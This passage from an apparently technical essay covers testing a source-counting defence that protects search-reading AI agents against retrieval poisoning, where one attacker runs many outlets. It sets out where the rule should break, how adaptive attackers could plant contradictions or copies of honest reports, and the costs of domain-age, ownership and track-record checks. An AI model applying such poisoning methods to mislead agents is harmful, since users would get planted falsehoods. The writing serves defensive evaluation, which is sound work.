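Testing six different numbers of origins, three numbers of outlets and three kinds of wording gives 54 combinations. Running 200 questions three times under each would take 32,400 runs, which is too many for an agent that spends several minutes on a question. Fewer runs are needed if testing begins with complete rewrites spread over many outlets. If the rule withstands those, the easier combinations need only a quick check.

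The number of questions limits how much a good result can prove. If an attack fails on all 100 questions, its true success rate could still be as high as 3 per cent. With 200 questions the figure is 1.5 per cent.

The developer should work out where the rule ought to break before running the test. The table shows planted passages against honest ones for an agent that reads ten, when one attacker controls several outlets that all rank well:

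| Outlets the attacker controls | Agent sees one origin, cap of two | Agent sees separate origins, cap of two | Agent sees separate origins, cap of one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 to 8 | 2 to 8 | 1 to 9 |
| 2 | 2 to 8 | 4 to 6 | 2 to 8 |
| 3 | 2 to 8 | 6 to 4 | 3 to 7 |
| 5 | 2 to 8 | 10 to 0 | 5 to 5 |
| 6 | 2 to 8 | 10 to 0 | 6 to 4 |

If every honest passage gives the right answer, a majority vote should fail at three unrecognised outlets with a cap of two, and at six with a cap of one. A rule that only requires two origins should fail at two outlets when nothing contradicts the claim. If the agent fails with fewer outlets, some honest passages may not answer the question, or the model may be giving the planted ones extra weight. Replacing the model's judgement with a count of answers would show which explanation is right.

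### Four results to report together

An attack success rate means little without the agent's accuracy when there is no attack and its abstention rates with and without one. A rule that discards most of the evidence also discards most planted passages, so it can lower attack success while making the agent less accurate, and an agent that abstains on every question has an attack success rate of zero.

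NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) shows how abstentions can affect a measured error rate. Between August 2024 and August 2025, the share of prompts to which ten leading chatbots gave false information rose from 18 to 35 per cent, while the share they did not answer fell from 31 per cent to zero. Among the prompts they did answer, the false share rose less, from 26 per cent (18 out of 69) to 35 per cent. The chatbots did get worse at separating true from false, but much of the apparent doubling came from answering questions they would once have declined.

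The third figure is how much money and how many seconds the rule adds to each question. The developer should also estimate what the attack would cost at the breaking point, including the price of the outlets and the work of getting them into search results. A rule that adds a cent to every answer and $60 to the price of an attack might suit an agent that recommends restaurants, but it would be a poor defence for one that approves payments.

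In the final and most important round, the attacker should know the rule, including its thresholds and list of exempt sites. It should have a fixed budget of identities and be able to practise on some questions before the test uses new ones. Chen and colleagues did not let their attacker see the defences' decisions, so their figures may understate what a persistent attacker could do. The attacker should also be free to pursue goals other than a false answer. Planting contradictions might make the agent abstain, and planting a copy of an honest report might make the agent treat the original as a copy and stop counting it.

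### Making identities cost more

The rule forces an attacker to create several identities, so making each identity harder to create strengthens every version of the rule. But it also makes it harder for honest newcomers to establish an identity.

Domain age is the easiest property to check. An agent that ignored sites less than a year old would have excluded the April 2024 wave of Pravda domains before the European elections that June. Those domains are now more than two and a half years old and would pass. Waiting also fails Douceur's test for a useful obstacle, because it uses up none of the attacker's resources. An attacker can register 50 domains on the same day and let them all age together, or buy old ones. A new local newspaper, however, would have to wait a year before the agent counted its reporting. The rule works worst for breaking news, since the first reports may come from new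 sites and accounts, and Guerra and colleagues found that planted claims about recent events were the most likely to succeed.

Verified ownership deals with the problem more directly, because it can show that a hundred sites have one owner. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* describes trusted certification as the only approach that could eliminate such attacks. But someone has to make sure that each party gets only one certificate, usually by hand or in person, and cancel lost or stolen ones. A rich attacker can pay other people to register. Dissidents and whistleblowers may be unable to register without endangering themselves, and small publishers may not bother. Verification also shows only who runs a site, so two verified owners can still agree to publish the same false claim.

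A record of accuracy is harder to fake, provided the agent counts only original reporting. Otherwise, an attacker could earn a good record by copying true stories from other sites. Suppose the agent estimates a source's reliability as (correct claims + 1) / (checked claims + 2), so that every source starts at 50 per cent. A source whose claims are all correct reaches 90 per cent after eight checked claims and 99 per cent after 98.

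An honest site can use its track record for years, while an attacker may lose one after a single lie. If building a record costs $5,000, a site that publishes 1,000 honest stories pays $5 for each. An attacker who needs two origins for one false claim pays $10,000. This difference depends on someone catching the lie, which took ten years in Zhemao's case. A record is also easier to build for sources whose claims are easy to check, so a site that covers a small town or a neglected language may never build one.

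Giving new sources less weight would be better than ignoring them. When checking whether a claim is confirmed, the agent could count all sources without a track record or a verified owner as a single origin. Fifty new websites could then supply at most one of the two origins a claim needs, and the other would have to come from a source that is harder to fake. A new source could leave this group by providing evidence the agent can check, such as a court document or an original recording.

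This rule would still be unfair to some honest sources. If a flood closes a bridge and the only reports come from two residents who set up websites that morning, the agent would not state the closure as fact. It could tell the user that two new local sites report the closure and that it has found no established source confirming it.
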